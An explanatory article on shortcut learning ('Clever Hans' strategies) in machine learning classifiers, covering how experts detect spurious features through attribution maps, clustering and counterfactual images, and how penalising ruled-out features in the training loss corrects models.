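# Correcting machine learning models with expert knowledge, and the limits of expert judgement as the standard

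## Right answers for the wrong reasons

Machine learning models learn from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Given enough photographs labelled "horse" or "no horse", a training procedure adjusts a model until its answers match the labels. The procedure doesn't specify how the model should reach those answers, so the model can match the labels by relying on something that anyone who knows the subject would call irrelevant. People with that knowledge (a radiologist for chest X-rays, almost anybody for horses) can notice this and try to correct the model, but they can also be wrong about what is irrelevant.

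Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, described what has become the standard example. They examined an image classifier for PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design that computes statistics from small patches of an image and passes them to a simple linear classifier. The researchers computed heatmaps showing which parts of each photograph drove the model's answer. On some horse pictures the heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, over a copyright tag. About a fifth of the benchmark's horse pictures carried such a tag, which nobody had noticed in almost a decade of use. When the researchers edited the tag out of a horse picture, the model no longer classified it as a horse. When they added the tag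 to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the model classified the car as a horse. A deep neural network adapted to the same 20 categories gave the same answer with and without the tag, and its heatmap covered the horse and rider.

Little of this was visible in the benchmark scores. On horses, the Fisher vector model reached an average precision of 80.45 per cent and the deep network 81.60, a difference that was not statistically significant. In hindsight the near-tie looks odd, because the Fisher vector model trailed by 13 points on cows and 24 on sheep. But the two models also scored about the same on chairs and sofas, so the scores alone would have given little reason to look for a copyright tag.

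Clever Hans was a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, exhibited in Berlin in 1904. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, and seemed able to read, spell and keep track of the calendar. That September, a commission of thirteen men reported that it had found no trickery, but took no position on whether the horse could think. Oskar Pfungst described the experiments that followed in *Clever Hans*. When he showed Hans cards with numbers on them, 98 per cent of 42 answers were right if the questioner knew the number, but only 8 per cent of 49 were right if nobody present could see the card. When he fitted Hans with large blinders, the horse answered correctly in 89 per cent of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6 per cent of those in which he could not. The questioners were giving him the answer without knowing it. Hans began to tap when they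 bent slightly forward after asking, and stopped when they jerked their heads slightly upward as he reached the right number.

### Why held-out data miss the fault

Developers normally split a collection of data at random, train a model on one part and test it on the other. This catches a model that has memorised its training pictures, but not one that relies on the copyright tag, because a random split puts tagged pictures in both parts. Suppose a collection has 200 tagged horse pictures and half the collection goes into the test set. About 100 of those pictures would end up there, and the rule "a tag means a horse" would label all of them correctly.

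The limit is easy to state exactly. Let $f$ be a rule that looks at the animal, $g$ a rule that also uses the tag, and $D$ the distribution that both training and test pictures come from. The two rules can differ in accuracy only on pictures where they give different answers, so

$$|\,\mathrm{acc}_D(f) - \mathrm{acc}_D(g)\,| \le P_D\big(f(x) \neq g(x)\big).$$

If the collection contains hardly any pictures on which the rules disagree, such as a picture of a tagged car, their scores will be close. A larger test set from the same collection only measures those scores more precisely.

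*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons on images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve that task: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to use position. It did well on new images with the same layout but did no better than random guessing once the researchers moved the objects. Nothing in the training images favoured shape over the other two rules, because all three fit them.

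The same thing happens with medical data, where the stakes are higher. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, cite a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays, and cancer detectors that picked up the staining practices of particular laboratories. They note that the data developers use to choose between models often contain the same correlation, so a model with this fault can score well at every stage of selection.

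Testing in a new setting exposes reliance on a misleading correlation only if the correlation doesn't hold there. The pneumonia detector did poorly on scans from hospitals not included in its training data. Hans, by contrast, passed what looked like an independent test. A sceptical zoologist named Schillings questioned the horse in von Osten's absence, got correct answers and became a believer. But Schillings, like von Osten, knew the answers and stood where Hans could see him.

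### Strategies, shortcuts and confounders

A model's *decision strategy* is the set of input features it relies on and the way it combines them to produce its output. A *shortcut*, or Clever Hans strategy, is a decision strategy that relies on an accidental correlation, so it works on the training data but fails when the correlation no longer holds. The copyright tag is a *confounder*, a feature that correlates with the label in the collected data but isn't a valid reason for it. In causal inference, the term has a stricter meaning, a common cause of two things that makes them correlate, but in research on correcting models it mostly has the looser one.

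It is harder to define what makes a reason valid. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives a formal definition based on the task. A correlation between the target and an input feature is spurious if the feature isn't relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decision on a spurious correlation. The survey's running example is a classifier that uses the background to sort birds into landbirds and waterbirds. The background correlates with the type of bird because waterbirds spend more time near water, whereas the link between horses and copyright tags came from the way someone collected the pictures. Whether a feature is a confounder depends on the task. If the task were to sort the photographs by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance the spurious one.

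The *reference standard*, often called ground truth, is the set of answers or measurements that developers score a model against. For the horse classifier, it was the benchmark's labels. A label records that a picture contains a horse but not how one can tell, so a model can agree with the reference standard for a bad reason.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An expert has to see a model's decision strategy before objecting to it. An *explanation* is an account of that strategy produced by some method, and the account may be wrong. Explanations come in several forms, and the horse classifier can illustrate three of them.

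An *attribution map* gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. The heatmaps of Lapuschkin and colleagues are attribution maps that divide the model's output $f(x)$ among the pixels, so that the pixel scores $R_p$ satisfy $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$. In the tagged horse pictures, the pixels of the tag received a large share of the output.

A *counterfactual* is an input altered just enough to change the model's answer. The horse picture with its tag edited out is a counterfactual made by hand. Comparing it with the original shows what the answer depended on.

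A *concept* is a property that people can name and that the model represents internally. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) includes a diagram of a network in which one internal unit responds to the horse and another to copyright tags. With an explanation in terms of concepts, an expert would see how much each contributed to the answer "horse". In a model that reads knee X-rays, a concept might be joint space narrowing, the shrinking of the gap between the bones. An attribution map can only mark the place on the X-ray, so the radiologist has to work out what about it mattered.

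An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what the model really does, and *plausible* if it matches what a person expects. Neither property implies the other. The heatmap over the copyright tag was implausible, but the editing experiments gave good reason to think it was faithful. The sum above is not evidence of faithfulness, since countless different maps would add up to the same output. A heatmap over the horse's head would have looked far more sensible but would have misdescribed this model.

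Von Osten believed, plausibly, that Hans could hear questions he asked only in inner speech, and he set out to demonstrate it. In 20 trials he blocked the supposed sound, for example with lined ear-muffs, and 95 per cent of the answers were wrong. In 28 trials he left a path for the sound, and every answer was right. When Pfungst repeated the trials, Hans sometimes answered correctly with his ears covered, and did just as well when Pfungst did not ask the question even inwardly. Pfungst attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. The 48 trials had matched the theory almost exactly because von Osten, who believed it, was unknowingly giving Hans the signals.

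Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, warn that an unfaithful explanation can lead people to reject a system or to trust it without good reason. They want developers to check an explanation's faithfulness first, but concede that faithfulness is still hard to define precisely and to measure.

### The expert as source and as standard

Experts have two roles. The first is to supply information that the training data lacks, such as the fact that copyright tags have nothing to do with horses. Developers can use this information to change the model. When a person does this during training, by looking at the model's explanations and correcting them as well as its answers, the procedure is called *explanatory interactive learning*. The second role is to serve as the standard, by deciding which of the model's reasons count as right.

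Whether a model's reasons are wrong depends partly on its purpose and partly on fact. A bird classifier's purpose determines whether it may use the background, which is why Geirhos and colleagues place the intended solution "in the eye of the beholder". Whoever commissions the model can decide that. But whether a faint texture in a scan reflects disease or the make of the scanner is a matter of fact, and an expert can be wrong about it. Geirhos and colleagues add that in medicine the aim may be to improve on human performance, in which case a model that copies the human rule falls short.

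Lapuschkin and colleagues write that people who know what a decision should rest on can judge whether the model's reasons are sound. People who don't know, but have grounds to trust the model, may learn something from it. Their example is a classifier that predicts splice sites in gene sequences, which researchers analyzed to find the motifs that determined its predictions.

### Four cases

An expert can approve of or object to an explanation, and the model's strategy can be valid or a shortcut. The four combinations call for different responses.

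| | The strategy is valid | The strategy is a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| **The expert approves** | Leave the model alone | Search for the fault beyond the data the expert has seen |
| **The expert objects** | Keep the strategy and revise the expert's view | Change the model, then test whether the change worked |

The expert knows which row applies, but nobody can tell which column applies from the explanation or the usual test score.

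When an expert rightly objects to a model's reasoning, as with the copyright tag, developers have to change the model. They then need to test it on pictures in which tags and horses appear separately, because the original test set would not reveal the improvement, just as it did not reveal the fault. When an expert rightly approves, the model needs no correction, and an unnecessary one could remove a feature it was using well.

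To an expert, approving a flawed model looks the same as approving a sound one. Linhardt and colleagues describe a user who receives a horse classifier from a third party and checks it on a small set of pictures that happens to contain no copyright tags. The answers are right and the explanations point to the horses, so the user approves the model. In use, it classifies cats with copyright tags as horses. The user made no error of judgement, because every explanation they saw was good. Linhardt and colleagues think this situation is likely wherever people build on large pretrained models whose training data they cannot inspect. More feedback on the same pictures would not help. The paper's remedy, explanation-guided exposure minimization, weakens the model's response to anything the approved explanations did not involve.

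If an expert objects to a valid strategy, a correction method will act on the objection as readily as on a sound one and remove something the model was right to use. Developers should leave the strategy in place, but only once they have evidence that does not rest on the disputed opinion. Such evidence can be hard to get, as studies of what models detect in knee X-rays illustrate.

When an explanation strikes an expert as wrong, the model may be at fault, the explanation may be unfaithful and describe something the model does not do, or the expert may be missing a piece of knowledge. Bove and colleagues assume that a counterintuitive explanation has already been shown to be faithful, and find that it can then help to repair a system or lead to a discovery. They also cite evidence that people tend to ignore information that conflicts with their experience. It makes sense to check faithfulness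 first, by altering the feature the explanation cites and seeing whether the model's answer changes. If it does, testing the model on data where the suspected correlation no longer holds can help to distinguish a faulty model from a gap in the expert's knowledge.

Carl Stumpf, the psychologist who had called for the commission on Clever Hans and sat on it, wrote in his introduction to Pfungst's book that he had not expected the signals to the horse to be movements. Supposed authorities rated horses' eyesight as poor, and he could not believe that a horse would see what the circus manager on the commission had missed. He had suspected some kind of nasal whisper. Trials with blinders showed that he had underestimated the horse's eyesight, and he said so in print. Von Osten, the horse's owner, watched Hans fail the same trials and flew into a rage at him, but by the next day he believed in the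 horse's intelligence as firmly as before. He later forbade further experiments, saying that their purpose had been to corroborate his theories.

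## How experts detect a faulty decision strategy

Pfungst found the signals to Clever Hans by watching the questioners' heads. An expert has nothing comparable to watch in a neural network, so somebody has to compute an explanation first. The kind of explanation limits which faults the expert can find.

### Single attribution maps

The simplest thing to show an expert is an attribution map of one prediction. Lapuschkin and colleagues made theirs with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the model's output score backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that contributed, until it reaches the pixels. The expert then checks whether the bright areas on the map should matter to the prediction.

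This works for a copyright tag, which sits in one spot with nothing else underneath it, but less well for faults that have no particular location. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that attribution methods can miss a model's sensitivity to an object's size, its position and the colours of the image. For example, the network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stars and moons was responding to the corner the star was in, but a map that highlighted the star would have looked fine.

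Bender and colleagues add that attribution maps can't highlight the absence of a feature. For example, suppose a linear model's score for "horse" is $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, and the map gives each feature the score $R_i = w_i x_i$. Let $x_k$ be 1 if the picture has a copyright tag and 0 if it doesn't. Then $R_k = 0$ for every picture without a tag, however large the weight $w_k$ is. If a horse picture falls short of the threshold only because it has no tag, an expert can't see that from the map.

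Experts can also miss a shortcut because they check only a sample of the pictures. Delzer and Bender note that looking at heatmaps one by one can't establish that a model consistently avoids a shortcut. About a fifth of the horse pictures had tags, so an expert who looked at ten of them at random would have had an 11 per cent chance of seeing no tag. If a confounder appears in only 1 per cent of the pictures, an expert who looks at a hundred at random will miss it more than a third of the time.

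### Clustering many maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues designed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to deal with the sampling problem. It groups a large number of attribution maps so that an expert can look at a few examples of each strategy instead of hundreds of separate predictions.

1. Compute an attribution map for every image of interest, such as all the pictures labelled "horse". This gives maps $h_1, \ldots, h_n$.
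2. Shrink each map by adding up the scores within the cells of a coarse grid, which makes small differences in position matter less.
3. Measure how similar the maps are to one another and link the similar ones. The result is a network of maps in which the link between maps $i$ and $j$ has a weight $w_{ij}$.
4. Use spectral clustering to find groups of maps with strong links inside the group and weak links to the rest.
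5. Plot the maps in two dimensions and have a person inspect the groups.

The fourth step needs some mathematics. Let $W$ be the matrix of link weights and $D$ the diagonal matrix whose entries are the row sums of $W$. In its simplest form, spectral clustering uses the matrix $L = D - W$, which has the property that

$$v^\top L v = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(v_i - v_j)^2$$

for any list of numbers $v$ with one entry per map. The right-hand side is zero only if all linked maps have the same number. So if the maps fall into $k$ groups with no links between them, $L$ has exactly $k$ eigenvalues equal to zero. If there are a few weak links between the groups, it has $k$ small eigenvalues, and then the values jump. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked through the eigenvalues by hand to judge how many groups there were. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended the method to larger collections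 by feeding the eigenvectors into t-SNE or UMAP, two standard algorithms for drawing high-dimensional data as a flat picture.

Delzer and Bender, for example, coloured half of the zeros red in a set of handwritten digits and left the other images white. SpRAy split the zeros into two clusters. In one the model was classifying by colour, and in the other by shape. An expert might not have noticed from a single map of a red zero that colour mattered. But the maps of red zeros resembled each other, and anyone who looked at the images in that cluster would see that they shared a colour.

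Clustering the attribution maps instead of the images makes a difference. Lapuschkin and colleagues tried both on 941 moments from a game of Video Pinball played by a neural network, and the maps separated the phases of play more clearly than the raw frames did.

SpRAy can't detect a strategy that leaves no trace in the attribution maps it clusters. A shortcut may also fail to form a cluster if the confounder appears in a different place each time, since the maps would then have little in common. SpRAy only finds groups, so somebody still has to know that the shape of a zero matters and its colour doesn't.

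### An audit of COVID-19 classifiers

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported models that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and examined what the networks had learned. Their first dataset followed the usual design, combining 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from a single American hospital with 408 COVID-19 X-rays that others had collected from journal figures and websites. Because the positive and negative images came from separate sources, any systematic difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues call this near worst-case confounding.

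The networks did well on new images from the same two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from a Spanish hospital system. The size of the networks did not explain the drop, because simpler models had the same problem. The positive images from journals might have shown more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, but the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

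They then looked at attribution maps. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as one would hope, but many also highlighted the laterality markers (the letters on an X-ray that show left and right), arrows drawn on the image, the image edges, the diaphragm and the heart's outline. The arrows are stronger evidence of a faulty strategy than the diaphragm is, because an arrow can't be a sign of disease, whereas the diaphragm is only somewhere radiologists don't routinely look for COVID-19.

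To capture differences the maps might miss, DeGrave and colleagues trained generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator, to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, which matches what radiologists look for. They also added and removed laterality markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered X-rays to the new class, so the alterations included most of the features the classifiers relied on.

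Finally, the researchers edited X-rays by hand. When they swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative image, each image's prediction shifted toward the class its new marker came from, and it shifted more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of an X-ray also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, which suggests that the networks relied on how patients were positioned.

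Some of these shortcuts also worked in Spain. The difference in positioning appeared in both datasets, and networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn that good results at an outside hospital don't prove that a model has learned to recognise the disease. They conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This conclusion is partly an inference, because they measured the half of the performance that disappeared but not how much each shortcut contributed to the half that remained.

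*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to check a dataset before training a diagnostic model on it. Its "detectives" are networks that each respond to a single image property, such as sharpness. If a sharpness detective can tell positive X-rays from negative ones, a diagnostic model could use sharpness as a shortcut. The study found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but found neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. An attribution map would be a poor way to find these shortcuts, because sharpness and contrast are properties of the whole image.

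### Counterfactual images for dermatologists

Attribution maps are hard to interpret for skin lesions because dermatologists consider several properties of the same small area, including its darkness, number of colours and pigment pattern. A bright patch over the lesion could indicate any of them. In 2023, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues instead used counterfactual images to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes (*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*). Two were smartphone apps already available to consumers.

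The researchers trained an image generator alongside each classifier. Given a photograph, the generator produced one version that the classifier would label benign and another that it would label malignant. The researchers trained the generator to keep both versions realistic and close to the original. They also modified an existing technique so that the generator would change an attribute only if the change moved the classifier's output in the intended direction. Dermatologists compared the two altered versions with each other rather than with the original, because a generator may leave some mark on everything it produces, and they could have mistaken that mark for part of the classifier's strategy.

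The audit covered photographs from ordinary cameras and images from dermatoscopes, which magnify the skin, so five classifiers required ten generators. Two dermatologists independently reviewed thousands of counterfactual images in random order, without knowing which version was which. For each pair, they first said which image looked more like melanoma, then described the differences in their own words.

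The difference the experts noted most often was the darkness of the lesion, which they mentioned in the majority of pairs. Most of the classifiers treated a darker lesion as more likely to be malignant, as dermatologists do, except for ModelDerm on dermatoscope images, a type of image it had not seen in training. Brown spots, hair, texture and a pink tint in the skin around the lesion also influenced some of the classifiers, though they didn't all respond in the same direction. In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin was the second most frequent difference, and it was consistently associated with a malignant prediction. It was most prominent for a classifier whose training images showed only light skin.

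DeGrave and colleagues checked the finding about pink tints by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images. Pinker images got more benign predictions from one classifier, DeepDerm, and more malignant ones from Scanoma, one of the apps. This matched the pattern in the dermatologists' notes. The researchers couldn't run the same test for most of the other attributes, because no available technique could reliably change a pigment pattern without changing anything else.

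Counterfactual images are limited by the generator that makes them and the people who describe them. A generator can change two features together. When the altered images showed darker skin, nobody could tell whether a classifier was responding to skin tone, lighting or the camera's settings. The notes record how often dermatologists saw a difference, which is only a rough guide to how much it mattered, since a subtle change might have a large effect. The method also reveals little about features that rarely appear in the images. The dermatologists could write down anything they noticed, but they might have overlooked patterns that have no name.

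Even a clear description didn't always show whether the classifier was at fault. Brown spots on the surrounding skin can reflect age or sun exposure, and sun exposure is a risk factor for melanoma, but no established guideline uses the spots for diagnosis. Agreement with the dermatologists didn't indicate accuracy either. Scanoma agreed with them most often about which image looked malignant, but other classifiers were better at identifying melanomas.

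Bender and colleagues also show counterfactuals to people, but use the answers to retrain the model.

### Models trained without labels

Many developers now build on a large model that someone else trained without labels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used explanation techniques based on LRP to look for shortcuts in such models and found them to be widespread. One such model can supply many applications, so a radiologist who spots a strange strategy in a diagnostic tool may have found a fault that came from the original model and that other tools share.

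An earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), examined models that learn what normal examples look like and flag anything unusual. People had marked the anomalous pixels in the test images, so the researchers could compare them with the pixels that led each model to flag an image. Every model they studied sometimes flagged images for the wrong reason, and the wrong reasons differed between models. Combining the models reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Experts seldom have such markings to compare against when they examine a new model.

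### How well people spot the fault

An expert may still miss a fault that an explanation could have exposed. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help when the user doesn't know what to look for. They added artefacts to image datasets and trained models that demonstrably relied on them. They then assessed attribution maps, concept-based explanations, and rankings of the training examples behind a prediction. None of these was effective at revealing an artefact that the user did not already know about. The results were especially poor for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also indicated that a model depended on an artefact when it did not.

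The researchers behind the COVID-19 audit suspected shortcuts from the start because there was so little training data for a new disease, according to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where they worked. They had a good idea of what they might find, so the audit is not the counterexample it may seem. They also tested their reading of the maps by editing the X-rays, which protects against false alarms.

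*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score any explanation method on its ability to detect unknown spurious correlations, and argues, more optimistically, that some methods may be effective. A good score would mean that the explanations contain useful information, but not necessarily that a radiologist looking at them would notice it.

People who use a model at work may not be looking for faults. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) spent a year working with 19 child-welfare screeners in a Colorado county, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The county was introducing a model that gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the likelihood that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The model was linear, so a person could read its weights directly. The researchers built a tool that showed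 how much each factor raised or lowered the score, and 13 screeners used it to assess made-up case data alongside real, anonymised descriptions of past reports.

The screeners liked the explanations and rated the list of factors as helpful in 92 per cent of their case analyses. But Zytek and colleagues saw no evidence that the screeners used the explanations to correct errors in the model's logic. Screeners tended to ignore the model when they thought it was wrong about a case. A team had five to ten minutes per case and would make its own assessment anyway, so it had little reason to stop and repair the model.

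One participant in the study noticed that missing dates of birth for two parents had substantially lowered a risk score, and couldn't imagine that this was protective. Correction methods need this kind of objection, but it can get lost. The tool let people change the details of a case to see a new score, but it didn't let them change the model. The study therefore doesn't show what screeners would have done with time set aside and a way to act on their objections. It does suggest that developers who want corrections have to ask for them, because showing explanations during ordinary work won't produce them.

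Users may also read more into an explanation than it contains. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (*Explanation Navigator*, 2026) interviewed nine people with no formal training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Each saw three explanations of one applicant's score: the contribution of each feature, a counterfactual giving the smallest changes that would improve the score, and curves showing how the score would change as one feature varied and the others stayed fixed. The researchers asked questions that each explanation could only partly answer.

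The participants rarely said that the information was missing. Seven of the nine inferred that the features that changed in the counterfactual were the most important ones for the original score, which doesn't follow. If deleting a copyright tag from a picture of a horse changes a model's answer, the tag was necessary for that answer, but the horse may have contributed more to the score. All nine tried to rank the features by the shape of the curves, which don't show how much a feature contributed to the current score.

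Giving people more explanations did not reliably help. When all three were on one screen, participants often stuck with a favourite and took the others as confirmation. A chatbot that supplied the appropriate explanation didn't correct the earlier misreading either. Xuan and colleagues then built a version that first tells users why the current explanation can't answer their question, and only then offers another. In an online study with 316 participants, this version significantly improved people's ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. The participants were lay people. A dermatologist would know more about the subject matter, but the mistakes concerned how explanations work, which medical training doesn't cover. Xuan and colleagues also cite earlier research that found widespread misuse of explanation tools among data scientists.

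The order in which people see a model's mistakes could also distort their feedback. Nourani and colleagues had earlier found that users who saw a system do well at first came to rely on it too much, while those who saw early errors underestimated it. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, tested whether order also affects how people correct a model, in two experiments with 713 participants. Each participant saw blurred photographs containing a face, with a box that supposedly showed which part of the image the model had used. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face. There was no real model, so the researchers could choose when the errors appeared.

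In the first experiment, 60 per cent of the model's boxes were right in every group, but the errors came mostly early, mostly late or evenly throughout. The timing of the errors made almost no difference to the quality of the feedback. On average, participants' boxes covered 76, 76 and 75 per cent of the face respectively. Timing had a clear effect only when the image was difficult and the model's box was wrong. In those cases, participants who had seen most of the errors early placed boxes that overlapped with the model's by 19 per cent, compared with 24 per cent in the other two groups. In the second experiment, participants believed that the model had been updated between two sessions. Its accuracy before the supposed update had no significant effect on how much they agreed with it afterwards.

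This is reassuring about order effects, but it is weak evidence about experts in difficult domains. The participants were lay people recruited online, and everyone knows what a face looks like. Image difficulty mattered far more than order. Participants covered 88 per cent of the face in easy images and 62 per cent in hard ones. Even the hard images had a definite right answer, which blurring had made difficult to see. But a dermatologist deciding whether brown spots near a lesion are a legitimate clue may not know the answer even when the picture is clear.

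## Penalising the features an expert rules out

The most direct way to act on an expert's objection to a feature is to change the loss, the number that training minimises, so that it penalises reliance on the feature as well as wrong answers. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) proposed a loss of this kind, and several later methods build on it.

### The loss, term by term

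Take $N$ training examples with $D$ features each (the pixels of an image, say) and $K$ possible labels. The expert supplies a mask $A$, a table of zeros and ones in which $A_{nd} = 1$ means that feature $d$ should play no part in classifying example $n$. Training then minimises

$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2.$$

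Here $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability that the model gives to label $k$ for example $n$, $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, and the $\theta_i$ are the model's parameters.

The term on the left is the ordinary prediction error, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The middle term penalises the model for relying on features the expert has ruled out. The derivative in it, known as the input gradient, measures how much the model's output would change if a feature changed slightly. Multiplying by $A_{nd}$ removes the features that the expert accepts, and squaring makes increases and decreases count equally. If the expert has masked the copyright tag in a horse picture, this term is zero only when small changes to the tag's pixels have no effect on the summed log probabilities. The term on the right is weight decay, which keeps all the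 parameters small regardless of what the expert has masked.

Suppose a linear model with two labels turns the weighted sum $\sum_d w_d x_d$ into a probability $p$ with the logistic function. The derivative is then $(1-2p)\,w_d$, so the penalty on a masked feature grows with $w_d^2$, and a large $\lambda_1$ pushes that feature's weight towards zero.

Ross and colleagues penalised large gradients on irrelevant features rather than rewarding them on relevant ones. Nobody knows in advance how large the gradients on relevant features should be, and even a relevant feature can have a gradient near zero when an example is far from the boundary between two labels. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the masked features, because a person's mask may be imprecise.

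### A worked example with two features

Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, and a model receives two measurements. The valid feature $x_1$ equals $y$ plus noise of variance 1, and the confounder $x_2$ equals $y$ plus noise of variance 0.25. The two noise terms are independent. In the collected data, the confounder predicts the label better because it is less noisy.

The best linear rule weights each feature by one over its variance, so it computes $s = x_1 + 4x_2$ and predicts that $y$ is the sign of $s$. When $y = +1$, $s$ has mean 5 and variance $1 + 16 \times 0.25 = 5$. The accuracy is therefore $\Phi(5/\sqrt5) = 98.7$ per cent, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

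Now suppose that at deployment the confounder is no longer linked to the label. It still takes values near $+1$ or $-1$, but its sign is random. Half the time the sign agrees with $y$, and the accuracy is still 98.7 per cent. The other half of the time $s$ has mean $1 - 4 = -3$ when $y = +1$, and the accuracy is $\Phi(-3/\sqrt5)$, or 9.0 per cent. The average is 53.9 per cent, barely better than chance. With the confounder's weight forced to zero, the accuracy is $\Phi(1) = 84.1$ per cent whether or not the link holds.

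A penalty of moderate strength leaves the confounder with a weight somewhere in between. The table keeps the valid feature's weight at 1.

| Weight on the confounder | Accuracy if the link holds | Accuracy if the link is broken |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.7% | 53.9% |
| 2 | 98.3% | 61.1% |
| 1 | 96.3% | 73.2% |
| 0.5 | 92.7% | 80.7% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Halving the weight from 4 to 2 barely lowers performance on the collected data, but it recovers only 7 of the 30 points lost at deployment. Forcing the weight to zero lowers performance by 14.6 points wherever the link still holds. If the link holds in some places of use but not in others, forcing the weight to zero improves overall performance once about a third of the cases come from places where the link is broken.

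### How strong a penalty, and whose mask

Developers normally choose $\lambda_1$ by trying several values and keeping the one that scores best on held-out data. That fails here, because the model in the top row of the table would always score best on held-out data with the same confounder. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the prediction error and the gradient penalty are about the same size, which meant a value of 1,000 in most of their experiments. A value ten times larger or smaller made little difference, but a much larger one reduced the model to guessing, because the labels then had almost no effect on training.

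They tested the method on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner of each image. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network that scored 96 per cent on ordinary digits scored only 55 per cent on this test. When they masked the squares, its score returned to the ordinary level.

The researchers knew where the squares were because they had added them to the images. An expert marking a confounder by hand would have to go through the images, though perhaps not very many. In another test, on tiny colour images, either of two rules gave the right answer, and the network always learned the same one. To make it learn the other, the researchers had to mask about 1,000 images, or 5 per cent of the set. Fifty were enough if every training batch included some of the masked images.

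Sometimes an expert can't name the irrelevant features in advance but would recognise a bad strategy when they saw it. For this case, Ross and colleagues suggest training a model, masking the features with the largest gradients, training again, and repeating. The expert then chooses among the resulting models. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover the ordinary score, but by the last repetition the network was again relying on the grey squares in some images.

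### Sugar beet leaves on agar

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied the loss to a problem from plant research and introduced the term explanatory interactive learning for the wider procedure. The task was to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves they had infected with *Cercospora beticola*, a fungus that causes leaf spot. They stamped small discs out of the leaves, placed them on agar, a nutrient gel, and photographed each disc on five consecutive days with a hyperspectral camera. The camera recorded the brightness of each point at many wavelengths from 380 to 1,010 nanometres, a range that extends into the infrared. Of the 2,410 samples, 504 were healthy, and only about half of the infected ones had visible spots.

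A network trained on the hyperspectral images reached 99 per cent accuracy, averaged over the two classes so that the many infected samples didn't dominate. A second network, given only the red, green and blue channels, reached 89 per cent. The researchers found 99 per cent suspicious for such a difficult task. They clustered the attribution maps much as SpRAy does and found two strategies. For healthy samples, the hyperspectral network relied on large areas of the leaf. For infected samples, it relied on the agar around the leaf, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The light reflected by the agar differed between healthy and infected samples, so the network had found a real pattern, but one that would be useless in a field.

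A plant biologist looked at the predictions and maps and decided that it was always wrong for the model to rely on the background. This one judgement yielded a mask for every image, with zeros on the leaf and ones everywhere else. The procedure was less interactive than its name suggests, since the researchers simulated the exchange between expert and model and retrained the network with the finished masks. They also changed the loss so that it penalised gradients at the network's last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. That layer still preserves the rough layout of the image.

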